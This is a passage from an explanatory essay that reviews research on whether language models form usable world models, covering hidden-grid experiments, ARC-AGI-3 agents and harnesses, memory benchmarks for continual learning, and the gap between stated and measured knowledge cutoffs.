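| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 10% | 3% | 4% |

In all 15 combinations of the three models and five graphs, demonstrations made deleting the grid more harmful relative to random deletion, and the change was statistically significant in 12. But this was partly because random deletion became less harmful every time. Deleting the grid itself became more harmful in only eight cases. Deleting the grid did more harm than random deletion in only one case without demonstrations but in nine with 16 demonstrations, which also gives some support to the claim that the map matters more.

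The effects are small, but the method may underestimate them because it left much of the map in place. After all 20 deletions, a new probe at the middle layer of Qwen3-4B could still rank about 70% of pairs correctly.

Two other observations fit the same account. With more demonstrations, the activations for the words in the examples matched the grid's layout more closely, reversing the loss that Lepori and colleagues had found. The final token also attended relatively more to the walk and less to the examples.

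### How much of the gain is elimination

Demonstrations can also teach a model the shortcut of avoiding words already used in a problem's examples. In the fruit example, this leaves only "cucumber", "plum" and the word the walk never visited, so the model's chance of guessing correctly could rise from one in 16 to one in three.

Matsutani and colleagues tested whether the models were using the map by shuffling the words of the final walk, which destroys the information about which words are neighbours. The Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so most of their improvement can't have come from using the map. The researchers accept that elimination accounts for a large part of it, but it doesn't account for all of it. When the models answered with one of the three remaining words, they were right more than a third of the time, which is better than guessing, and they did better still with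 demonstrations. However, the most detailed evidence about moving and deleting the map comes from the models for which the order of the walk mattered least.

The results for newer closed models are more convincing. The team tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus with reasoning off or at its lowest level, asked for one-word replies, and capped each reply at 16 tokens. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy, far more than elimination could achieve on the four-by-four grid. Shuffling the walk clearly reduced these models' accuracy, so they were using the relations between words. But nobody outside the companies can inspect the models' activations, so we don't know whether the map moves in them as it does in Qwen3.

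The team also tried demonstrations on more practical tasks with open models. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model is given a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In Mind2Web, it chooses the next action on a web page. In the Othello task, it continues a list of moves from a game that the prompt doesn't name. Demonstrations from other puzzles, websites and board positions improved performance on all of these tasks.

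This shows that the prompting method is useful, but it is weaker evidence about world models. The open models solved too few ARC-AGI puzzles completely, so the team counted correct cells instead. Copying the input grid gets more than half of the cells right on both sets. In Othello, choosing any empty square gives a legal move 41% of the time. Demonstrations could help models find simple strategies like these. The team did not run the deletion experiment on these tasks.

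### A missing ability or an untriggered one

Lepori and colleagues think truly adaptable agents will need training methods and architectures that let them use what they represent. Matsutani and colleagues' results suggest that models already have some of this ability and that a better prompt can bring it out. The shuffling test supports the first view for the small open models. The second view seems more plausible for GPT-6.1-Terra, since its accuracy improved greatly while its weights stayed the same.

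But 32 solved problems could teach the model, in context, a procedure for answering this kind of question, not just trigger an existing ability. A one-sentence instruction would better test whether the ability only needs triggering. The hints given to the 2025 models were close to such an instruction, and they helped only partly. A larger grid would also make elimination nearly useless. For instance, six examples on a ten-by-ten grid would leave 87 words.

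The difference matters in practice because an office assistant that reads a week of emails won't normally see solved problems from other firms with different procedures. This is closest to the condition with no demonstrations, although developers could add demonstrations to the assistant's instructions or train it on many problems of this kind.

Tests with realistic documents suggest that supplying information doesn't ensure that a model can use it. *CL-bench* (2026) is a set of 1,899 expert-written tasks that depend on new knowledge in the prompt, such as fictional legal systems and invented game rules. Without that material, GPT-5.1, the top-scoring model at the time, solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks. The scoring is strict because an answer has to pass every item on a checklist, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page. With about 17 items per task, a model that passed each one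 95% of the time, independently, would solve only about 42% of tasks.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined in these tasks to the task or its context, but twelve methods for helping models learn from context gave only limited gains over putting the full context in the prompt. This is evidence that a better prompt often won't fix the problem. However, the context states 72% of these requirements outright, so the benchmark tests whether a model can carefully apply written rules more than whether it can infer hidden structure.

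Newer models have improved quickly on related tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests from September 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without written reasoning. It solved 92% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 55% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 28% and 1% for GPT-5.5. It scored 100% on chains of up to ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the model completed interactive puzzles in fewer actions than the human baseline.

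Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, so to solve one without written reasoning, a model must infer something from the prompt and apply it to a new case within its activations. Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the improvement, because the format has been public since 2019. Also, none of these tasks requires a model to recover a map from a random walk. But the gains are large enough that the failures of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on hidden grids are weak evidence about what the best models can do now.

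## Agents in unfamiliar environments, within one session and across sessions

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and adds the result to the context window, and the model chooses again. Unlike a model that reads a random walk, an agent influences what it reads next, so it can test a guess about its surroundings by acting on it. This is closer to what Sutton means by learning from experience than the word grids are.

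### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games made to test agents in unfamiliar environments. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the rules are or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic controls, and later ones combine rules that the player had to discover earlier.

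Finishing a level is weak evidence that an agent understands the game. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025), written when only a few preview games existed, describes a program that explored systematically using a graph of the game's states. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, many more than the language-model agents of the time. A graph of visited screens is like the lookup table for noughts and crosses. It gives the result of every move the program has tried, but contains no information about screens the program has never reached.

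The benchmark therefore scores agents on how few actions they need. For each level they complete,

score = (h / a)²

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first attempt. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Reasoning between moves is free, so the way to a high score is to predict what an action will do without having to try it.

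The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of ten members of the public finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From a maze to moving patrols

One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize watched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play it in a setup that let the model write and run code. Astra started with the layout, writing maze_solver.py to find routes. It then wrote combat_solver.py for the rules of fighting, patrol_solver.py for the patrols' movements, and sync_state.py to compare the predictions with what the game then showed.

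On a fixed map, a planner needs to know only which cells connect. The third program also has to account for moving patrols, because a corridor that is empty now may be blocked in four turns. It works out the state of the game after each planned move, which makes it a transition model in Sutton's strict sense. The fourth program provides something like the surprise that Sutton says language models lack, because a mismatch between the prediction and the screen shows that one of the rules is wrong.

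But these rules are in program files, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model in terms of a network's activations. Astra's code shows that the agent as a whole has a world model it can use to plan, but not that the network has one in their sense. Writing the rules down may also avoid a problem Lepori and colleagues found with adaptive world modelling, where models made poor use of a layout in their activations but often coped when the prompt gave the coordinates.

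Astra also recorded rules when it could not run code. In the game s5i5, the player changes the lengths of coloured parts with on-screen controls. Astra's notes recorded the current lengths, the coordinates and effect of each control, and a step-by-step plan with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". ARC Prize had seen other models take notes like this, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

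Requiring a model to work this way can help a great deal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness, or software that connects a model to its task. Schema has the model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the 25 public games, compared with 13.33% in the official setup. The team reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, but that could hardly explain so large a difference.

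A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of particular games. ARC Prize tested this by hiring researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then trying them on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

Hidden games give better evidence that writing code works in general. Midway through its annual competition, ARC Prize (2026) awarded a prize to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the team behind the model, Tufa Labs, had later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

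### What the adapted setup kept

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly from a best of 0.5% at launch. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% in the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) noted that it was the first model to reach 100%.

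| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted setup came from an investigation of the July result. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

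Bigio and Sanders changed both settings. They kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's adapted setup makes the same two changes, while its standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep.

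Neither change gives the model any information about the games, and the weights are the same in both setups, so the difference in scores comes from what stays in the context window. The comparison resembles the test suggested for the office assistant, in which we remove the possible sources of an answer one at a time. GPT-6 Astra improved from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. There should have been little private reasoning to keep in that case, so a fuller record of the game probably accounts for much of the gain.

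The standard setup is harder because the model has to decide, while still playing, what it will need to know later. Fable 5.2's 79% shows that models have become much better at this. An agent faces the same decision at the end of a session, but also has to guess which task will come next.

ARC-AGI-3's games are still easier to model than an office. As ARC Prize points out, they are deterministic and have fixed goals, so a rule that an agent has confirmed once will keep working. The score also depends only on the situations an agent meets while winning. Vafa and colleagues' networks, trained on taxi rides, found valid routes through Manhattan even though their implied street map was incoherent, and an agent could likewise win a game with wrong beliefs about parts it never visited. A stricter test would let the agent explore freely and then have it predict what happens in situations chosen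 by someone else.

### Carrying notes into the next session

When a game ends, the rules that Astra worked out disappear with the context window unless something saves them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) separates the two places where an agent could keep what it has learned. Let θₙ be its weights after n updates, sₙ the stored material that outlasts a session, and eₙ its latest experience. An update rule U then produces the next version of both:

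(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

In nearly all commercial agents, θ stays the same and only s changes. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares such a system to a person with anterograde amnesia, who has old memories but can't form new ones and so depends on diaries and whiteboards. For a model, the diary may be a profile of the user, a file of instructions loaded at the start of each session, a collection of documents that the model searches when asked a question, or the summaries from compaction.

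*MRFoundry* (2026), a system of agents for magnetic resonance imaging research, keeps a careful notebook for each project, with an index, a record of every run (including failed ones) and a set of lessons. Each lesson records what the agent observed, the supporting evidence, where the lesson applies and when to check it again. In a later session, the agent reads the index, picks out lessons that look relevant and checks whether they fit the current data and software. If new evidence conflicts with a lesson, the agent can narrow or replace it while keeping the original record.

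An entry in this form for the expense procedure might read: "The finance desk approves large claims. Evidence: Tuesday's memo and two paid claims. Scope: above £500. Check again if a claim comes back unpaid." The last two sentences matter most because they preserve the £500 limit and give the assistant a reason to doubt the note after the next reorganisation.

Information can be lost or misused at each stage. When the agent writes a note, it has to judge what a fresh copy of itself would not know. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay arguing that notes are enough for most purposes, attributes the poor performance of early memory features mainly to the difficulty of this judgement. To judge well, a model has to tell apart what it knows from its weights and what it learned in the current context, and predict how another copy will interpret the note.

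Agents can also load notes that are irrelevant to the task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that learns a rule from bugs at the boundaries of a range. If all tasks share one memory, the rule may later appear in prompts about sorting, where it doesn't belong. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a similar problem in Kimi K2.5, which tends to mention whatever its notes contain, even when the conversation is about something else.

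A note can also cover the right subject but be out of date. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) points out that a stored procedure may match the type of task but rely on an assumption that no longer holds. A search for notes about expense claims would find Monday's procedure as easily as Tuesday's.

### Separating experience from skill

An agent that does well on its fortieth task may have learned from the previous 39, or it may have been good at such tasks from the start. Testing whether it can retrieve the right note doesn't settle this, since an agent can find a note and gain nothing from it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran every system twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh each time. (The benchmark has no connection with CL-bench, despite the similar name.)

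In their database task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews with deliberately unhelpful labels. For example, a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase is verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may send up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers these quirks should need fewer queries as it answers more questions.

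The normalised gain is

gain = (r_exp − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

where r_exp is the average reward with experience, r_fresh the average without it, and r_max the highest possible average. Suppose an agent starting fresh uses 12 queries per question, for a reward of 0.2, and an experienced one uses three, for a reward of 0.8. If the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The agent has made three quarters of the improvement that was open to it.

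The other tasks cover software, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts, poker and radio signals. In the radio task, an agent reads 90 scans and reports which channels have a transmitter. Some transmitters fall silent for long periods, and the agent can list them during those periods only if it remembers earlier scans.

Asawa and colleagues compared several kinds of memory. The simplest keeps the whole history in the context window. In the notepad system, the model rewrites its own notes at every turn. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and loads the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a "playbook" after each task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses compaction. The reward column places each system on a scale from the level of GPT-5.4 starting fresh to the maximum.

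| Memory | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
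| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show why both measures are necessary. With its whole history available, the model learned something from experience but still did worse than GPT-5.4 did with no experience.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. The table only partly supports this. The whole history clearly beat the notepad for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Mem0 gained as much as the whole history did with the same model. The sequences also contained only tens of tasks, so the history rarely outgrew the context window, which is when external memory is most useful. The comparison does show that turning experience into notes can lose much of what made it useful.

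The best system made only about a quarter of the possible improvement. But nobody knows how much an ideal learner could have gained, and the study doesn't report a score for people. The models also predate GPT-6 Astra, whose results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models would do better here too.

Results also depend on the order of the tasks. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences in which parts of earlier solutions are useful later. For example, an agent might first write a function that cleans up dates and later need it in a larger program. They compared these with ordinary sequences, in which earlier solutions may not be useful. Memory designs performed similarly on the ordinary sequences but differed more clearly on the constructed ones. On ordinary sequences and on new tasks outside the sequence, memory often helped only slightly and sometimes made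 agents worse. A benchmark of unrelated tasks may therefore make every memory system look useless, while one built around reuse may overstate how useful memory would be in an office where few problems recur.

*ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 connected tasks in each of five fields, ordered from easy to hard. Agents generally did better when they worked through the tasks in sequence, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the model and the field.

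### Old beliefs after a migration

Halfway through the database task, tables get new names and columns get new formats, so some of what the agent has learned is now false. Asawa and colleagues often saw models hold on to early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. This is close to Sutton's complaint about surprise. The agents had everything they needed in the context window to notice the mistake, but the feedback didn't change their behaviour enough.

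The Bayesian account of in-context learning suggests one reason. A model that assumes the layout never changes will need a lot of contrary evidence to abandon a layout supported by twenty questions' worth of evidence, while a model that allows for occasional changes would give more weight to the latest result. A person who gets an error message from a query that worked yesterday will usually suspect at once that somebody has changed the database.

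Notes can make this worse. A history contains the original observations in order, so a model can see that the failures are recent. A note such as "prices are in cents" usually lacks its date and evidence, so the model may treat it as an established fact. Asawa and colleagues report that memory systems introduced both false generalisations and outdated beliefs.

Each system's gain can be divided into two parts. *Stability* is the gain on the first task after the environment changes, when the agent has only its older experience to use. *Plasticity* is the gain on later tasks, after the agent has received feedback about the new situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, but it adapted more slowly than Claude Code and the systems that kept the whole history. GPT-5.4 with its whole history had almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated practice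 in the same version of the environment. Such an agent may seem to have learned how databases of this kind work when it has learned only the current one.

No system learned the structure of the disease task. Each study of a population in this task contains misleading correlations, so an agent has to combine evidence from several studies to find out what affects the outcome. Experts had confirmed that this was possible, but scores stayed close to zero. Better notes would not have helped, because even the systems that kept the whole history failed to draw the right conclusion.

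### Whether good notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that agents can learn on the job without any change to their weights. After each task, the model would write a few short memories that it always loads, such as "this company prefers me to communicate in German", and detailed documentation that it looks up when necessary. In the essay's example, the context window holds a million tokens, a task needs 500,000, and the agent adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each of ten tasks a day. The memories would fill the remaining 500,000 tokens in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which could compress the old notes and continue. If the agent needs only 1,000 new tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days.

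The essay also proposes a way to train models to write better notes. One copy of the model does a task and writes notes. Other copies then use those notes on further tasks, and the reward depends on how well all the copies do. Most of the later tasks would resemble the first, but some would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. A length penalty would stop it from writing everything down. The proposal is only a sketch, and the essay reports no experiment.

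The best evidence for this position comes from the games. As the essay points out, a summary written during compaction serves the same purpose as a memory written for a later session. GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% with the help of compaction, so a strong model can evidently preserve what it needs in a summary, at least while it is still playing the same game. A reader of the essay also cites a study in which models searched a long input with code instead of reading all of it, and did better even on inputs short enough to read whole. If this works for a year of office records, the context window doesn't need to hold them all at once.

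*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* accepts that notes may be enough, but gives two reasons for doubt. Finding the right item among millions of tokens remains difficult, and in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changes to the weights could create new ones. Byrnes's argument about linear algebra makes the same point. The essay's best evidence is an experiment in which a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With in-context learning alone, the model largely forgot the first language once it received material on the second, while a version that updated some of its weights retained most of it. The model was a modified Llama, much weaker than those that now solve ARC-AGI-3, so the forgetting may not be a general limit of in-context learning.

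The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. *Prosaic Continual Learning* distinguishes having the right information from being more capable, and concedes that its method provides only the information. It says new abilities come with the next model. The essays still disagree about whether jobs require abilities that a model lacks and that can't wait for the next release. For example, an assistant that needs to know who approves a £700 claim only lacks information, but recognising a doctored receipt may take a skill that an experienced clerk has built up over thousands of receipts and could only partly describe.

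ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this because each of its games is a computer program, so a complete written description of the rules always exists and the agent only has to find it. Continual Learning Bench includes less neatly defined problems, such as reading an opponent at poker, where even the best system gained very little. But Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that changes its weights, so we don't know whether one would have gained more.

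The evidence so far favours notes for facts, preferences and explicit procedures, provided that the notes record their scope and the agent rechecks them. For skills, the training scheme in *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests a useful experiment in which one agent practises until it stops improving, writes notes of any length, and passes them to a fresh copy. If the copy does as well as the original, the notes left out nothing important. Finding out whether some skills can't be fully written down would require the same test on an agent that learned by changing its weights, because an agent with fixed weights has only had text to learn from.

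## The delay between a change in the world and a retrained model

Because their weights stay fixed, deployed models show how long a change in the world takes to reach the weights, and what goes wrong in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), published about a year later, tested it on multiple-choice questions about financial events, without notes or search. The model answered 37.0% correctly for events in January 2025 and 27.2% for events in February 2025, when guessing would score 25%.

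### How a cutoff forms

A model's cutoff falls before its release because developers need time to train and test it after collecting the text. *LLMLagBench* (2025) explains that major updates are rare because adding each week's news to a finished model would be impractical for the largest networks and would risk catastrophic forgetting.

The text doesn't cover its final months as well as earlier ones. People go on writing about an event for years, and a copy of the web made in June consists mostly of pages that are much older. A model can therefore know little about the last months before its stated cutoff. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source actually reflects. Their method needs no access to the training data. They take documents that change over time, such as Wikipedia articles,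 and measure how surprising each month's version is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. A source's effective cutoff is the month whose version has the lowest perplexity. If a developer states a cutoff of June, but the model has its lowest perplexity on the March edition of a firm's online expenses handbook, the effective cutoff for the handbook is March. Cheng and colleagues found that effective cutoffs often differed greatly from the reported ones, and that one model could have several.

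FinCutBench tests factual knowledge with 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, half in Chinese and half in English, about things that first became public in that month. Li, Wan and colleagues plot a model's accuracy by month and fit a line with a high level, a decline and a low level. They call the first month at the low level the boundary. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy starts to fall on questions about October 2025 and reaches the boundary at June 2026, which is also the model's stated cutoff. Its knowledge of financial events therefore thins out over the eight months before the cutoff.

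The boundary also depended on the subject. For Haiku 5.5 it was March 2026 for the movements of whole markets, June for industries and supply chains, and August for economic policy. Questions on individual shares and funds showed no decline. These dates are rough because each subject has only 50 questions a month. But newspapers cover interest rate decisions far more than share index movements, which may explain part of the difference.

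### Stated dates and measured dates

The table compares the developers' stated cutoffs with the boundaries from FinCutBench. The gap is the time between the end of the stated period and the release.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Released | Gap | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 7½ months | February 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months | not tested |
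| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 months | June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 months | not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | September 2026 | 4 months | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3 months | June 2026 |

The cutoff dates for the Fable models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, and the date for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives no date for Anthropic's November release, and Li, Wan and colleagues list no official date for the DeepSeek and Qwen models they tested. The boundary for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell about four months before its release, and the boundary for the largest Qwen3.5 model about ten months before. A Qwen model with four billion weights showed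 no detectable decline, possibly because it had retained too few of these facts for a decline to be visible.

Developers also define "cutoff" differently. Anthropic's table of models uses a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Haiku 4.5 this is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 because it counts all the training data. The measured boundary is imprecise but agrees with the earlier date. When Li, Wan and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, most of the boundaries fell between July 2024 and April 2025.

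Both OpenAI models knew of events after their stated cutoffs. GPT-6 Astra, with data to the end of April, should have reached the low level in May but reached it in June. GPT-5.6 Sol should have reached it in March but also took until June, though the resampled dates for Sol range from March to June. Later material may have entered during fine-tuning, or some answers may have been public before the month the benchmark assigns them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's actual knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. It treats the release date as the only firm limit, and even that fails if the developer later adds facts to the system prompt, the instructions placed at the start of every session.

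The gap between a model's knowledge and the present is shortest at release and grows for as long as the model stays in use. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it still listed Haiku 4.5 among its current models, though Haiku's reliable knowledge had ended 18 months earlier. Fable 5 will remain available until at least June 2027.

### Whether a new release brings new data

The retraining lag depends on when a change happens as well as on how fast developers work. If someone uses only Anthropic's Fable models and always switches to the newest, a rule that changed on 1 February 2026 came just too late for Fable 5. That person had to wait seven months, until Fable 5.1 came out, for a model whose weights could include the change. For a rule that changed at the end of June, the wait was only two months.

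More frequent releases shorten this wait only if the new models are trained on newer data. Anthropic gives a January 2026 cutoff for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and an August 2025 cutoff for both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) both state a March 2026 cutoff.

The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash adds that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, in line with the rest of the Gemini 3 family. A blogger's survey, *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), found that Google gave only this date for the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash. The simplest explanation is that Google pre-trained a base on older text, then added newer material on some subjects. The card's only information about the training data is that the model is based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, so we can't tell whether the newer material came from more pre-training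 or from fine-tuning.

In the autumn of 2026, Google released four models in seven weeks. These probably share a base model rather than coming from four new pre-training runs, although a company with enough computers could do several runs at once. Models released in quick succession may therefore get better at programming or using tools while their knowledge of the world barely changes.

### Misjudging the present

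A language model has no clock, so unless software puts today's date in the prompt, the model has to rely on what it learned about the present in training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this with 18 facts that change repeatedly, asking about each in three ways. It tested two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model with a training cutoff around 2023, before and after fine-tuning. It classified each answer as correct for 2023, correct for an earlier year, invented, or a refusal.

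The answers didn't consistently point to one year. Some had once been correct but were out of date, even though the training data extended past the change. We would expect this if years of text about a former officeholder outweigh a few months of text about the new one. The models had only one billion and seven billion weights, and much larger models may do better.

Models can also be wrong about the limits of their knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 that gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing of any later event. Such a denial is weak evidence, since fine-tuning can teach a model to state a cutoff regardless of what its weights contain. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares what models claim to know with what they can answer. It quizzed GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B on 1,340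 dated facts, and separately asked whether they knew each of 2,226 facts. A model underreports if it claims fewer facts than it can answer and overclaims if it claims more. As its title indicates, the paper concludes that models don't reliably report what they know.

These mistakes matter because a model that misjudges what it knows will also misjudge when to look something up.

### When the prompt and the weights disagree

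When a prompt gave the weekdays in a shuffled order, Llama adopted that order, which shows that a prompt can override a strong pattern from training. Financial forecasting is a more realistic test, because the prompt can set a date in the past while the weights contain what happened next.

In one experiment, Li, Wan and colleagues gave four models market data up to the end of a month and asked them to rank 30 assets by expected return for the next month. They scored each ranking by its correlation with the actual returns, then subtracted the score of an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, for the same month. For US assets, this relative score was 0.33 lower in months after the models' boundaries than in months before their knowledge began to decline. The most likely explanation is that the models had been using remembered outcomes, which were not in the prompt. For Chinese assets, the fall was only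 0.05, which could easily be chance. Three of the four models had only three months of data after the boundary, so the size of the US effect is uncertain.

Company earnings gave a different result. When asked to recall a company's earnings per share for a given quarter, GPT-5.6 Sol came within five cents or 10%, whichever was larger, 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of the time for results published after its boundary. This margin was wide enough that a sensible guess often passed. The models were then asked to forecast earnings for the same quarters, using only documents from before each quarter began. If Sol had used the figures it remembered, its forecasts should have been much better for the earlier results. But neither Sol nor any of the other three models differed detectably from the older model in forecasting error.

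As with the hidden grids, Sol had the information but apparently made little use of it when the task changed. Nobody can yet predict well which source a model will rely on in a given task. Some researchers avoid the problem by training models, such as DatedGPT, only on text from before a chosen date.

A developer who wants a model to rely on the prompt over its training data may have to say so in the prompt. Willison (2026) reproduced a notice from a Claude system prompt about Anthropic's suspension of access to two of its models in June 2026, to comply with US export controls. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The notice gives the dates, explains that the events came after the model's training data, and adds that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Anthropic presumably thought that stating the facts might not be enough, because a model whose training data doesn't cover an event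 may treat a question about it as a mistake.

### What search repairs

Most assistants can now search the web or a firm's own files, which puts current text into the context window without retraining the model. This works very well for a question like "Who approves expense claims above £500?" The question specifies the fact that may have changed, so a search will probably find a recent memo about it, and the assistant only has to read the answer.

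A search tool helps less when nothing in the request suggests that a fact might be out of date. Suppose an employee asks for a polite email to the head of department requesting approval of a £700 ticket. The assistant can write the email without searching, but if someone else now approves such tickets, the employee will send it to the wrong person. *LLMLagBench* notes that models with search tools can fail to recognise that a question is implicitly time-sensitive. Search results can also be incomplete. They might include the old procedure and a discussion of the planned change, but not the memo that put it into effect.

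Even this email assumes that the department still exists and has a head, that employees may book their own travel and that the firm still reimburses them. A model could search to check each assumption, but that would take far longer than writing the email. A person who works in the firm rarely faces this problem, because they hear about a reorganisation whether or not they ask. Someone else has to decide what to tell the assistant, as Anthropic did with its notice.

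Errors can reveal some of the remaining assumptions. If a programming agent calls a function that a software library has since renamed, the program will fail with an error message and the agent can look up the new name. An email to the wrong manager produces no such message, or produces one days later in a different session. Even quick feedback doesn't always help. For example, the database agents kept relying on the old layout after a migration.

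### A training method the models had not seen

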